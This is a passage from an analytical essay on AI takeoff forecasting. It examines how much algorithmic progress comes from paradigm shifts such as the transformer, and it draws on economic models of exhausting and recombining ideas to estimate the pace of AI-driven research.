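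Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes and compared how quickly performance improved with computing power. A modern transformer and one without its later refinements improved at nearly the same rate. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), the design that the transformer replaced, improved more slowly, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The researchers then extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² calculations, the 2023 value on a long-run trend for notable models (the largest models of that year used far more). At that scale, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012. They attribute 352-fold of this to the transformer and 3.7-fold to "Chinchilla" scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divide computing power between model size and training data.

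The next table converts these gains into doublings of S and into years of progress, assuming a normal pace of threefold growth a year. It also includes reasoning training. A 2026 review in Epoch AI's newsletter cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the computing power.

| Advance | Estimated gain | Doublings of S | Years of progress at threefold a year |
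|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, at 2023 scale | 352-fold | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| Early reasoning training | About 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Chinchilla scaling, at 2023 scale | 3.7-fold | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| The other improvements up to 2023, combined | 2.6-fold | 1.4 | 0.9 |

If we leave out reasoning training, which came later, the transformer accounts for 72 percent of the gain in logarithmic terms. Ho and colleagues put the total gain up to 2023 higher, at 22,000-fold. Even if small improvements made up the whole difference between the reconstruction and that total, the transformer's share would be 59 percent.

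These shares rely on a long extrapolation. The LSTMs in the experiments had at most 20.5 million parameters, and Epoch AI calculated in its review that the conclusions extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest training runs. The review, which seems to describe an earlier version of the paper, also reports a total gain of more than 20,000-fold at 10²³ calculations. The current version gives a 3,360-fold gain at about one-eighth of that scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer and Chinchilla scaling still account for most of the gain if the difference between the two slopes is 25 percent larger or smaller. But they acknowledge that few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap.

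The estimated share of progress from radical advances also depends on the period studied. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a recent model that matches its performance for $73. Both are transformers, so the 600-fold saving came without a change of architecture. The post tentatively attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 8 to better training data, 5 to better learning algorithms and 2.5 to more efficient use of the chips. Excluding cheaper hardware, the gain is still 100-fold in seven years within one paradigm, so a forecaster who studied only those years would conclude that radical advances hardly matter.

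Epoch AI's review similarly suggests that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, and their estimates stop in 2023. The transformer's 72 percent is therefore its share of improvements in model design and training methods, which probably overstates its share of all software progress.

### Why a gain can start small and keep growing

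An advance whose benefit depends on scale doesn't fit the usual picture of a jump. Suppose that a model's error, measured above the lowest level it could ever reach, falls in proportion to C^(−a) with the old method and C^(−b) with the new one, where C is training compute. The new method matches an old run of size C with f(C) times less computing power, where

f(C) = k C^(1 − a/b)

and k is a constant. If a and b are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger, the gain grows with C. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM rises by about 63 percent a year when training compute grows 4.1-fold a year. This implies an exponent of about 0.35, so a tenfold increase in compute makes the advantage 2.2 times as large.

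Suppose a new architecture has the same exponent and breaks even with the old one at 10¹⁹ calculations. At 10¹⁷ it needs five times as much computing power. At 10²¹ it needs five times less, at 10²³ 25 times less, and at 10²⁵ about 126 times less. A laboratory that tested it only at 10¹⁷ would probably reject it.

Developers can partly avoid this mistake by training at several small sizes and comparing the slopes, but a slight error in a slope becomes a large one when extrapolated over several orders of magnitude. The opposite mistake is also common. A researcher who helped train GPT-4.5, quoted in Epoch AI's review, says that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. AI researchers who could run thousands of small experiments but few large ones would risk both mistakes.

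Scale dependence also makes a single invention look like years of steady progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical case in which developers switched to the transformer in 2018 and then changed only the size of their models. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was ten times as large at 2025 scale as at 2018 scale, the usual method would show a further tenfold gain in algorithms, or about 39 percent a year, even though nobody had discovered anything after the switch. Progress over the same years would be zero if measured against an ordinary transformer.

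This helps explain why estimates of the transformer's share range from 20 to 72 percent. Ho and colleagues assigned most of the growth in the transformer's advantage to the general trend, although they recognised that it might deserve credit for making larger models worthwhile. The invention was a discrete event, but most of its benefit arrived as drift in the Lévy process, so a modeller who looked only for sudden rises in S would miss most of the benefit.

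Takeoff models that hold hardware fixed are especially sensitive to how much progress comes from using old inventions at larger scales. If C stops growing, f(C) stops growing too, and an old invention yields no further gains. Suppose that S has been tripling each year, but that using the transformer at larger scales accounted for a 1.63-fold gain each year. New discoveries then account for only the remaining 1.84-fold gain. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of r, which assumes that S and research effort both triple every year, would fall from 1 to 0.56, and progress on fixed hardware would slow down instead of remaining exponential.

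Epoch AI's review makes the same criticism of existing takeoff models, but also notes a correction that would make a software intelligence explosion more likely. Many estimates of r assume that software efficiency improves threefold a year, while the review's author thinks it has recently been improving about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold. On balance, he considers an explosion less likely than before but still possible, because better data might allow rapid progress without larger training runs, and AI researchers might find methods that work well at the existing scale, as Cunningham and colleagues also suggest.

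### Could a breakthrough lead directly to very powerful AI?

No measured advance in AI has been both large and sudden. The transformer's estimated 352-fold gain applies to models trained six years after its invention. A forecaster who expects a larger or faster jump therefore has to argue that the next paradigm will differ from past ones.

Some people in the field take this possibility seriously but don't think it is the most likely outcome. One forum commenter gives about a 10 percent chance that a big algorithmic breakthrough, made over about a month, will lead to very powerful AI when AI beforehand was well below that level. The same commenter gives about a 40 percent chance, with a lot of uncertainty, to a less abrupt case, in which very powerful AI arrives while a paradigm shift from the previous year is making progress substantially faster. A separate forum estimate is for a sudden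 jump worth at least two years of overall AI progress, or perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective compute. The estimate is 10 percent for such a jump before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20 percent for one at any time before AI far surpasses people. A 400-fold jump would be slightly larger than the transformer's estimated 352-fold gain.

The main argument for lower numbers is that the first version of a new method is usually poor. Somebody finds a version that slightly improves on existing methods, others refine it, and the total gain is spread over months or years. The commenter behind the 10 and 40 percent estimates also makes this argument, with reasoning models as an example. OpenAI had a prototype by November 2023, ten months before it released a preview of o1. Companies also test ideas on small models first, which spreads out the gains. However, they train their largest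 models only occasionally, so a single release can combine several improvements.

The argument is weaker if a method is useless until it is nearly complete. Nuclear weapons needed a critical mass of material, so years of research produced no explosion, and then the first bomb was thousands of times as powerful for its weight as any earlier explosive. The main disagreement is over whether intelligence is like this. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers the idea that general intelligence depends on one simple algorithm, which would bring a huge gain as soon as someone found it. AI Impacts replies that large discontinuities have been rare even though people have discovered many simple things, so the idea requires some reason to think intelligence is unusually simple.

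A new paradigm can be important even if its first versions are poor, because it can speed up later progress. After the superconductor that caused a 140-year jump, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 degrees before. A takeoff model could represent a paradigm with a poor first version as a small jump in S and a lasting increase in μ. Over a year or more, the increase in μ might matter much more than the jump.

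## Exhaustion models and the move to a new paradigm

In exhaustion models, each paradigm has a limited stock of improvements. As researchers use it up, their returns fall, which gives them a reason to look for a new one. In a quality ladder, by contrast, the chance of a major advance doesn't depend on how much researchers can still gain from the last one. The economist Ola Olsson developed several exhaustion models based on a geometric picture of knowledge.

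### Ideas as points in a space

Olsson (2000), in *Knowledge as a Set in Idea Space*, treats each idea as a point in a space with many dimensions. In ordinary research, people create new ideas by combining two old ones, and the result lies on the straight line between them:

new idea = w × (first idea) + (1 − w) × (second idea), with w between 0 and 1

In Olsson's model, ordinary research produces convex combinations of known ideas, meaning new ideas that lie somewhere between existing ones, as a hybrid car lies between a petrol car and an electric one. Such combinations fill gaps between known ideas but never reach beyond the outermost ones. Technological opportunity is the size of the gaps that remain. Once they are all filled, ordinary research can produce nothing new, and Olsson concludes that research can then escape diminishing returns only through a paradigm shift.

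Suppose a field's knowledge is a filled square with sides of length 2. Somebody then makes a discovery, represented by a point 3 units out from the middle of one side. At first it is useless, because nobody knows how to connect it to existing technology. A radical innovation is a line connecting the square to the point. The line has no area, so it adds nothing that people can use yet, but researchers can now fill the triangle between the point and the nearest side. The triangle's area is 3, so filling it increases knowledge from 4 to 7 and reduces opportunity to zero again. A discovery twice as far away would have opened up twice the area.

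*Technological Opportunity and Growth* (Olsson, 2005) incorporates this idea into a growth model. Researchers make incremental and radical innovations deliberately and discoveries by accident, so opportunity is exhaustible in the short run but renewable in the long run.

Two historical examples from *Technological Opportunity, Long-Run Growth, and Convergence* (Growiec and Schumacher, 2007) are inventions that were almost useless at first and gained nearly all their practical value from later refinements. Joseph Niépce's first camera needed eight hours to take a picture, about 10,000 times longer than the two or three seconds photographers needed by 1851. Richard Trevithick's steam locomotive of 1804 was so heavy that it broke its own rails.

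If AI researchers run a hundred times as many experiments during takeoff, they will probably make more accidental discoveries that could lead to a new paradigm. But if the next paradigm depends on a discovery from outside the field, such as a finding about the brain, more AI research may not bring it any sooner.

### When to stop refining

Radical innovation is costly and risky. Olsson (2001) argues in *Why Does Technology Advance in Cycles?* that it becomes profitable only when refinement has nearly exhausted the existing opportunity and driven profits towards zero. Suppose a radical project costs $100 million and has a 20 percent chance of earning $600 million, for an expected return of $1.20 per dollar. If successive $100 million investments in refinement return $3, $2, $1.50 and $1.10 per dollar, a company will refine three times before it attempts the radical project. A company that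 dislikes risk will wait even longer.

This implies that radical innovation should be most common when growth is poor, and Olsson reports some empirical support. In Sweden, innovation surged in the 1930s, 1970s and 2010s, all periods of industrial crisis. But crises change more than technological opportunity, so the surges may have had other causes.

Recent AI history fits exhaustion models less well, because researchers have found new approaches while the old ones were still producing large gains. Google switched its translation service to LSTM networks in late 2016 and greatly improved its quality, yet its researchers introduced the transformer only months later. OpenAI had a prototype reasoning model within eight months of releasing GPT-4, when larger pretraining runs were still improving models. A takeoff model that allowed new paradigms only after the old one had stalled would miss such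 cases.

*Long Waves and Short Waves* (Jovanovic and Rob, 1990) describes the choice more generally. Researchers weigh the prospect of a major new discovery against the chance of successfully refining past ones. Their decision depends on two parameters, one describing their beliefs about what they might find and the other the cost of a new discovery relative to a refinement.

How long researchers should keep refining an approach depends on how long it takes to find a new one. Suppose that successive months of refinement add 8, 4, 2 and 1 units of progress, and that finding a new approach with the same prospects takes three months. If researchers move on after two refinements, they gain 12 units every five months, or 2.4 a month, compared with 2.0 if they move on after one refinement and 2.3 after three. If the search took twelve months, it would be best to make four refinements first. A laboratory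 that doubts anything better exists will also keep refining, and may never find out whether it was wrong.

### How long a paradigm lasts

To calculate the length of a paradigm, let T be the number of doublings of S that it still offers. If each researcher finds a fixed fraction of the remaining improvements each year, then

dT/dt = −δLT

where L is research effort and δ is a constant. Progress in S, in doublings per year, is δLT. Opportunity falls exponentially at rate δL, so the time until one twentieth of the initial stock is left is

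ln(20) / (δL)

At δL = 0.3, this is ten years. Ten times the research effort reduces it to one year. But suppose researchers start looking for a successor only at this point, and the search takes two years however many people work on it. Ten times the effort then shortens the full cycle from twelve years to three, not to 1.2.

If AI speeds up refinement by a factor of a and the search by a factor of b, the cycle lasts 10/a + 2/b years. The next table assumes that every paradigm starts with ten doublings and that researchers use 9.5 of them before moving on.

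| Speed-up of refinement | Speed-up of search | Full cycle | Average doublings of S per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 12 years | 0.8 |
| 10-fold | None | 3 years | 3.2 |
| 64-fold | None | 2.2 years | 4.4 |
| 10-fold | 2-fold | 2 years | 4.8 |
| 10-fold | 10-fold | 1.2 years | 7.9 |

The 64-fold case corresponds to the contribution of research labour at the end of the baseline takeoff. Once refinement is ten times as fast, doubling the speed of the search raises average growth more than speeding up refinement by a further factor of 6.4 does. If the search does not speed up, growth cannot exceed 4.75 doublings a year.

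A laboratory can avoid part of the wait by starting the search for the next paradigm early. If a separate team begins searching at the start of each paradigm, without taking researchers away from refinement, the cycle lasts only as long as the slower of the two activities. That is ten years without AI and two years if AI speeds up refinement tenfold, in which case the refiners finish after one year and have little to do for the next.

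The rule of leaving a paradigm at one twentieth is also arbitrary. If the next paradigm will be just as rich, researchers should leave when the rate of progress falls to its average over the whole cycle, including the search. Without a speed-up, they should leave after about three years, with 40 percent of the opportunity unused, which raises average growth from 0.8 to 1.2 doublings a year. With tenfold faster refinement, they should leave after about nine months, with 11 percent unused. Faster refinement therefore makes it worth using more of each paradigm's opportunity, even though researchers leave it sooner.

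Olsson found that a larger research workforce has an ambiguous effect on growth in the short run but brings more frequent paradigm shifts in the long run. The equation for T shows how this can happen. With ten doublings available and δL = 0.3, S initially grows by three doublings a year. With twice as many researchers, S would initially grow by six doublings a year, but they would use up opportunity faster. After 2.3 years, the larger group would be making slower progress than the smaller one. After four years, S would be growing by 0.5 doublings a year with the larger group and 0.9 with the smaller one.

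By the fourth year, the larger group of researchers would have completed 9.1 doublings, compared with 7.0 for the smaller one, and it would be ready for a new paradigm after five years instead of ten. Its growth rate in the fourth year would be lower, however, so someone who compared only that year's rates might wrongly conclude that extra researchers slow progress.

The smooth takeoff models lack a second variable like T, the remaining opportunity. T also changes the feedback loop. As S rises, the AI workforce grows and exhausts the paradigm sooner, but it can't get more than T doublings from that paradigm.

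### Refining and searching at the same time

In Olsson's 2005 model, either all researchers refine the current paradigm or all of them look for a new one. Growiec and Schumacher (2012), in *Technological opportunity, long-run growth, and convergence*, trace this to an assumption that each activity has constant returns to labour. If a hundred researchers always produce a hundred times as much as one, it makes sense to put everyone into the more valuable activity.

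With duplicated effort, the calculation changes. If output rises with the square root of the number of researchers, the first of a hundred people to move to radical research produces 10 percent of what all hundred would, and refinement loses only 0.5 percent. It is then almost always worth doing some of both. Growiec and Schumacher describe the two activities with a pair of equations. In the notation of the Jones equation,

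dA/dt = δ L₁^λ B^μ

dB/dt = γ L₂^λ A^ν − δ L₁^λ B^μ

A is knowledge and B is opportunity. L₁ researchers work on refinement with productivity δ, and L₂ researchers attempt radical innovation with productivity γ. Each refinement moves one unit from B to A, and only radical innovation adds to B. The exponent μ measures how much opportunity helps refinement, and ν measures how much existing knowledge helps radical innovation. Setting B equal to A in the first equation gives the Jones equation, with μ in place of 1 − β.

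The long-run result depends on the exponents μ and ν. If they are equal and the number of researchers grows at rate n, knowledge and opportunity both grow at the rate λn/(1 − μ), as in Jones's theory. If ν is larger, opportunity grows faster than knowledge. If μ is larger, Growiec and Schumacher conclude that refinement uses up the opportunity and growth eventually stops.

That conclusion seems too strong if a fixed share of researchers keeps working on radical innovation. Adding the two equations shows that A + B increases by exactly the flow of radical innovations, which keeps rising as the workforce and its knowledge grow. Refiners then use up new opportunity almost as fast as it appears, and knowledge grows at λn/(1 − ν), which depends on how productive radical research is, not on how good the refiners are.

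Growth stops if radical innovation stops or dwindles to almost nothing. If A is 100 and B is 20, refinement alone can raise A to 120 at most. In a takeoff, growth could stop this way if AI systems did all the refinement and neither humans nor AI systems looked for new approaches.

Progress in this model can oscillate even though researchers work on both activities and nothing is random. When opportunity is plentiful, moving researchers into refinement is worthwhile. Refinement depletes that opportunity, and moving them back then becomes worthwhile. A takeoff model with these equations could therefore produce fast and slow periods without any jump process, though the changes in speed would be gradual, unlike the arrival of a single breakthrough.

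Growiec and Schumacher also find that a market can divide researchers quite differently from the optimal division, partly because those who exploit opportunity ignore how their work reduces what is left for everyone else. AI companies that refine the same published method are like fishing boats that share one stock of fish. Each company has a reason to collect the easy gains before its rivals do, and less reason to pay for a new approach that those rivals could copy.

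These equations also raise a problem for estimates of r. Economists usually estimate r by fitting a single equation to data on research effort and productivity, and that equation leaves out changes in opportunity. Suppose μ = 0.5 and research effort is constant. If B falls by three quarters, progress falls by half. An economist who fitted the Jones equation would conclude that ideas had become permanently harder to find, although a radical innovation could restore the old pace. Estimates of r would tend to be too low late in a paradigm and too high soon after a new one begins.

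### Do AI researchers speed up both activities?

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare improvements to apples on a tree. People can eventually reach all of them. AI agents pick faster but can reach only the lowest ones. If h is the share of apples within the agents' reach, and x and y are the amounts of searching by people and agents, then

apples remaining = h e^(−x−y) + (1 − h) e^(−x)

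Suppose people have already picked half of the apples at every height, and agents can reach the lowest 60 percent of the tree. The agents will quickly find the remaining apples there, which make up 30 percent of the original total. The other 20 percent are out of reach, and running the same agents again adds nothing. If the next generation can reach 80 percent of the tree, it gets another one-time gain of 10 percent of the original total.

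After each gain, people find the same fraction of the remaining apples per month as before. Progress has jumped ahead but hasn't permanently accelerated, whereas in most takeoff models better AI keeps raising the rate of progress. Cunningham and Shetty still expect the overall trend to look fairly smooth, because companies release new models often, AI also helps people with their own work, and human discoveries create new openings for agents.

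This pattern can still lead to self-sustaining progress if agents' improvements make the next generation much better. Suppose that each extra point of reach gives access to f points of new improvements, each of which adds c points to the next generation's reach. The gains grow if f × c is above 1. If f × c is 1.2, an initial gain of 10 points leads to gains of 12 and then 14.4. If it is 0.75, the same initial gain leads to gains of 7.5 and then 5.6, and the total never exceeds 40. As in the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the outcome depends on how much easy progress is left.

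Evidence that Cunningham and Shetty collected by April 2026 suggested that agents found mostly shallow improvements. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, two improvements by AI systems cut training time by about 1 percent each. Muon, a training algorithm that people developed in the same competition, cut it by 21 percent. Cunningham and Shetty thought that pretraining would be especially hard for agents, because testing whether a change works at scale takes long, expensive experiments.

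OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which the company published in September, also describes an uneven change. Its researchers used agents more in every category of research between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of what the agents wrote. People still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. (A plan can be short and still matter a great deal, so the amount of text is a poor measure of the agents' influence.)

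OpenAI released more detailed figures in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded without human help in an estimated 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users. The success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Part of the increase may have come from changes in which tasks researchers gave to agents.

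As a rough illustration, suppose that all tasks of one kind take equally long, agents need no human time when they succeed, and people redo every task that agents fail. A success rate of 79 percent then makes human labour 4.8 times as productive, while 25 percent makes it only 1.3 times as productive. The 25 percent rate is surprising because Cunningham and colleagues expected AI to help most with work such as making trained models cheaper to run. Perhaps OpenAI's researchers gave agents harder tasks of that kind.

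Neither kind of task is a search for a new paradigm, so the figures can't provide the value of b in the cycle formula. But if agents' success varies threefold between two kinds of engineering, there is little reason to assume they speed up refinement and radical search equally.

Agents' share of the ideas also seems to be growing. In The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's interviewees credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the area where Cunningham and Shetty had expected agents to struggle. Interviewees still criticised the agents' research judgement, but one researcher had no confidence that people's advantage in ideas would last.

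Even an AI with excellent ideas might need a long time to establish a new paradigm if the paradigm's advantage showed up only in large training runs. Suppose half of the two-year search is thinking and small experiments, and the other half is large runs that can't overlap. Doing the thinking and small experiments ten times faster would shorten the search to 1.1 years, and no further speed-up of them could bring it below a year. AI researchers could save more time by predicting which approaches would scale, so that they needed fewer large runs.

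### Estimating what is left

All these calculations require a value for the remaining opportunity, which nobody can observe in advance. *Technological Opportunities and Growth in the Natural Resource Sector* applies the same kind of model to natural resources, where a drastic innovation creates a new stock for companies to exploit. Geologists can drill test wells to estimate how much oil a field contains, but AI researchers have no comparable test for undiscovered ideas.

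Steady progress doesn't show that a paradigm has much room left for improvement. Suppose a paradigm has ten doublings left and S grows by 1.6 doublings a year. After five years, two doublings are left. Progress is proportional to research effort times the doublings left, so a company could have kept the same pace by gradually increasing its effort fivefold. Another year at that pace would leave 0.4 doublings and require 25 times the original effort. Progress could look normal until shortly before the paradigm ran out, especially in an industry that was already expanding its research quickly.

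If effort is constant, the remaining stock can be estimated from the slowdown, since it equals current progress divided by the rate at which progress is falling. Suppose a laboratory measures three doublings a year, and 2.2 a year later. Progress is falling at a continuous rate of 0.31 a year, so about seven doublings are left. But if the correct second figure was 2.6, about 18 are left. Estimates of software efficiency are rarely accurate enough for this method.

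Records of individual improvements may be a better proxy. The nanoGPT speedrun reduced training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records between May 2024 and April 2026, an average cut of 4.4 percent per record. If the percentage cuts shrank steadily despite similar effort, the competition would probably be running out of improvements. Even then, one idea from another field could reverse the trend. In November 2024, for example, a method from a 2015 computer-vision network cut the time by 8 percent. The speedrun also covers only one small model, and a technique that makes no difference at that size might matter in a large training run.

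Agents could make such measurements more systematic. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to a small training program over two days, and about 20 of them helped. If only five of the next 700 changes helped, that would suggest the agent had already found most of the improvements it could find.

A laboratory could also estimate how many improvements there are to find by using a method that ecologists use to count animals. It would start two agents separately on the same program and compare what they found. If each found 20 improvements and 10 were the same, the estimated total would be 20 × 20 / 10 = 40, of which the agents would have found 30. This would probably be an underestimate, because both agents would tend to find the easiest improvements. The estimate would also leave out any improvements that neither agent could find.

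These proxies all measure opportunity within the current paradigm, so a modeller needs a way to decide where one paradigm ends and another begins. *Technological Paradigms and the Measurement of Innovation* proposes a formal definition of a paradigm that also helps separate incremental from radical innovation. Researchers might use the definition to classify past advances consistently, but they can't use it to predict how many doublings the next paradigm will offer. A modeller would have to draw that number from a wide range, as Davidson and Houlden do with the distance to the ceiling.

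## Recombinant growth and new ideas from old ones

In models of recombinant growth, combining existing ideas is the source of new opportunities, whereas in exhaustion models it uses up a paradigm's opportunities. Each useful combination becomes an ingredient for others. Once inventors had the light bulb, they could use it to make headlights and desk lamps. In AI, the transformer combined the attention mechanism of earlier translation systems with shortcuts between layers taken from a computer-vision network. Reasoning models combined language models with reinforcement learning.

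### From too few combinations to too many

In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) compares research to plant breeding, in which an agricultural station crosses existing varieties to get better ones. With A ideas, there are A(A − 1)/2 possible pairs, so going from 10 ideas to 100 increases the number of pairs 110-fold, from 45 to 4,950.

The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through an example. Researchers start with 100 ideas, test every pair and find that 1 percent of the pairs work. They now have 149 ideas and about 6,000 new pairs to test. Growth looks unremarkable at first, with about 210 ideas after the second round and 600 after the fourth. But there are about 1,900 after the fifth round and 17,600 after the sixth, which leaves 153 million untested pairs. If each test costs $1 million, the output of the US economy in 2020 would have paid for only 21 million of them.

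Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit to growth is people's capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones, and not the supply of potential ideas. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, restate the mechanism in an equation. If H potential ideas share a research budget J equally, then

useful new ideas = H × π(J/H)

where π is an idea's chance of success, which depends on how much researchers spend on it. Suppose that an idea with a budget of x million dollars succeeds with probability x/(x + 100), and that the total budget is $1 billion. With 10 potential ideas, each gets $100 million and five succeed. With 100 potential ideas, 9.1 succeed, and with 1,000, 9.9 do. No number of potential ideas would produce more than 10 successes.

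Therefore, once potential ideas are plentiful, the number of useful ones is proportional to the research budget. In a takeoff on fixed hardware, this budget consists of AI labour, which is proportional to S. If each useful idea adds the same amount to S, the growth rate of S is constant, as in the baseline with r = 1. This assumes that ideas stay equally hard to develop. In Weitzman's model, growth can stop if they get harder and can become infinite if they get easier.

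### Infinite growth and the adjacent possible

Some combinatorial models have no research budget. The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the phrase "adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from what already exists. In a 2019 model by Koppl, Devereaux, Herriot and Kauffman, which the psychohistory essay describes, people combine the things around them at random. A pair has some chance of producing something useful, a combination of three has a lower chance, and so on. If M is the number of things that exist, the "adjacent possible" equation for the next period is

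M(t+1) = M(t) + α₂ × (number of pairs) + α₃ × (number of triples) + …

where α₂ and α₃ are the chances of success.

In continuous time, M (the number of things that exist) becomes infinite by a fixed date, even if people combine only two things at a time. There are about M²/2 pairs, so M grows at a rate proportional to M². If 100 things exist and people invent one more in the first year, M reaches 200 after 50 years, 1,000 after 90 years and 10,000 after 99 years, and becomes infinite after 100 years.

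A long period of slow growth followed by an explosion resembles the history of income over the past two thousand years, but not over the past century, when income per person in the leading economies grew at a fairly steady rate. The main objection to the equation is that it assumes people can try every combination, however many there are. It also gives a pair that failed last year the same chance of success this year, which may suit random tinkering but not researchers who keep records. A takeoff modeller who used the equation would have to add a limit on the number of tests, and growth would then depend mainly on that limit.

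### Searching for the best draw

Weitzman's model counts useful ideas but doesn't measure how good they are. The light bulb mattered because it was a better source of light than the candle, not because it was a second one. Samuel Kortum (1997) modelled research as draws from a distribution of quality, in which only the best draw so far matters. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022; journal version 2023) combined this approach with Weitzman's.

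The result depends on the distribution's upper tail, which gives the chance of a very good draw. Suppose that an idea's chance of having a quality above x is e^(−x), which is called an exponential tail. Out of K ideas, K × e^(−x) will on average be better than x. The best one will typically be near the level that only one idea exceeds:

K × e^(−x) = 1, so x = ln K

Each thousandfold increase in the number of ideas therefore adds 6.9 to the best quality. With a Pareto tail, the chance of exceeding x is x^(−a), and the same calculation gives x = K^(1/a), so each thousandfold increase multiplies the best quality by a constant factor of 1000^(1/a).

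| Ideas tested | Best quality, normal distribution | Exponential | Lognormal | Pareto, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 22 | 32 |
| 1 million | 4.8 | 13.8 | 116 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 6.0 | 20.7 | 403 | 31,600 |

Suppose the number of ideas tested, K, grows at a constant percentage rate, perhaps because the number of researchers does. If the distribution of idea quality has a Pareto tail with exponent a, the best quality also grows exponentially, at 1/a times that rate, which is Kortum's result. If the tail is exponential, the best quality rises only linearly, so its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. To keep that rate constant, ln K itself would have to grow exponentially.

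Jones showed that combinations can provide this many draws. If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N recipes, and ln K is 0.69 × N. Doubling N from 20 to 40 raises the number of recipes from a million to a trillion and doubles the best quality, from 13.9 to 27.7. In Jones's model, the number of ingredients researchers have evaluated follows the same idea production function that takeoff models use for S. The best quality then grows smoothly too, which is one possible justification for the smooth curve.

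Kortum's theory implies a constant number of valuable new ideas per year, even as the number of researchers grows, because each idea brings a large proportional gain. In Jones's combinatorial theory, the gains get proportionally smaller, so exponential growth requires more and more ideas each year. Jones found that yearly numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially, which favours the combinatorial theory. However, changes in patent law and companies' habits can also raise the number of patents.

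Combinations produce steady growth only with some distributions of quality. If quality is lognormally distributed, as citations to research papers roughly are, a combinatorial number of draws makes the growth rate rise without limit.

### A paradigm as a lucky draw

A new paradigm might simply be an exceptionally good draw. Jones's analysis implies that after K ideas, the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1/K, whatever the distribution. The distribution determines only the size of the improvement. With an exponential tail, the chance that a new record is at least twice as good as the old one is about one in a thousand after a thousand ideas and one in a million after a million, so large leaps practically disappear as a field matures. With a Pareto tail and a = 2, a quarter of new records are at least double the old one and 1 percent are at least ten times as good, however good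 the old record was.

The Pareto case also links the size of leaps to the returns to software research. Suppose S is the best draw so far and the number of draws is proportional to cumulative research input. Doubling the input then multiplies S by 2^(1/a), so r equals 1/a. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of r = 1.2 corresponds to a = 0.83. With a tail this heavy, the median new record would multiply S by 2.3, and 15 percent of new records would multiply it by ten or more. If research worked this way, returns high enough for progress to accelerate would also make it very uneven. Progress could still look smooth if S depended on many separate searches, as in an economy with many quality ladders.

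Additional AI labour would accomplish much less with an exponential tail. Suppose a field has tested a million ideas before takeoff and AI researchers raise the total 4,096-fold. The quality of the best idea would rise by 60 percent, compared with 64-fold under the Pareto tail with a = 2.

### A new ingredient

Ten ingredients make 1,024 possible recipes, counting the one with no ingredients, and an eleventh raises the total to 2,048. Every new ingredient doubles the number of recipes, so a doubling alone isn't evidence of a paradigm shift. If recipe quality has an exponential tail, the doubling raises the quality of the best recipe only from 6.9 to 7.6. If researchers can combine only two ingredients at a time, the eleventh raises the number of combinations by 22 percent, from 45 to 55.

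An ingredient could open a new paradigm if it improved the recipes that contained it. Suppose the eleventh ingredient triples the quality of every recipe that includes it. The best of those 1,024 recipes will have a quality of about 20.8, three times the old record. Every later ingredient will also add three times as much as it would have before, because researchers can combine it with the eleventh. Attention has worked somewhat like this, since researchers went on to use it for images, speech and protein structure.

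This model has the second variable that smooth takeoff models lack. Difficulty depends on the number of ingredients researchers have already evaluated rather than on S. A new ingredient that triples S therefore triples the AI workforce but hardly changes the difficulty, so at p = 0.5 growth becomes 1.7 times as fast. The weakness is that nobody knows how to count the ingredients of AI research. Attention could be one ingredient or several, depending on how finely a modeller divides it.

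### AI as a search aid

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, use a combinatorial model to study how AI could help researchers. If the world has A ideas, each researcher has access to A^φ of them, with φ between 0 and 1. At φ = 0.5, a researcher in a world with 10,000 ideas can use 100 of them, or 1 percent. If the total quadruples, the researcher can use 200, but this is only 0.5 percent. The 100 ideas have 2^100 possible combinations, and the number of discoveries is proportional to

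(Z^θ − 1) / θ

where Z is the number of combinations and θ measures how well researchers can search them. As θ approaches zero, this expression approaches ln Z, and the model turns into the Jones equation. Doubling the ideas that a researcher can use, from 100 to 200, then merely doubles the number of discoveries. At θ = 0.05, it increases them 33-fold.

AI can raise either parameter. A better search engine for existing knowledge raises φ, which permanently raises growth in this model. Increasing φ from 0.5 to 0.6, for instance, makes long-run growth a quarter faster. An AI system that predicts which combinations will work, such as one that selects promising drug molecules, raises θ. Agrawal and colleagues assume that this effect is temporary, because the number of combinations eventually becomes too large for any search technology, and θ falls back towards zero. If θ instead stayed even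 slightly above zero, the growth rate would eventually rise without bound.

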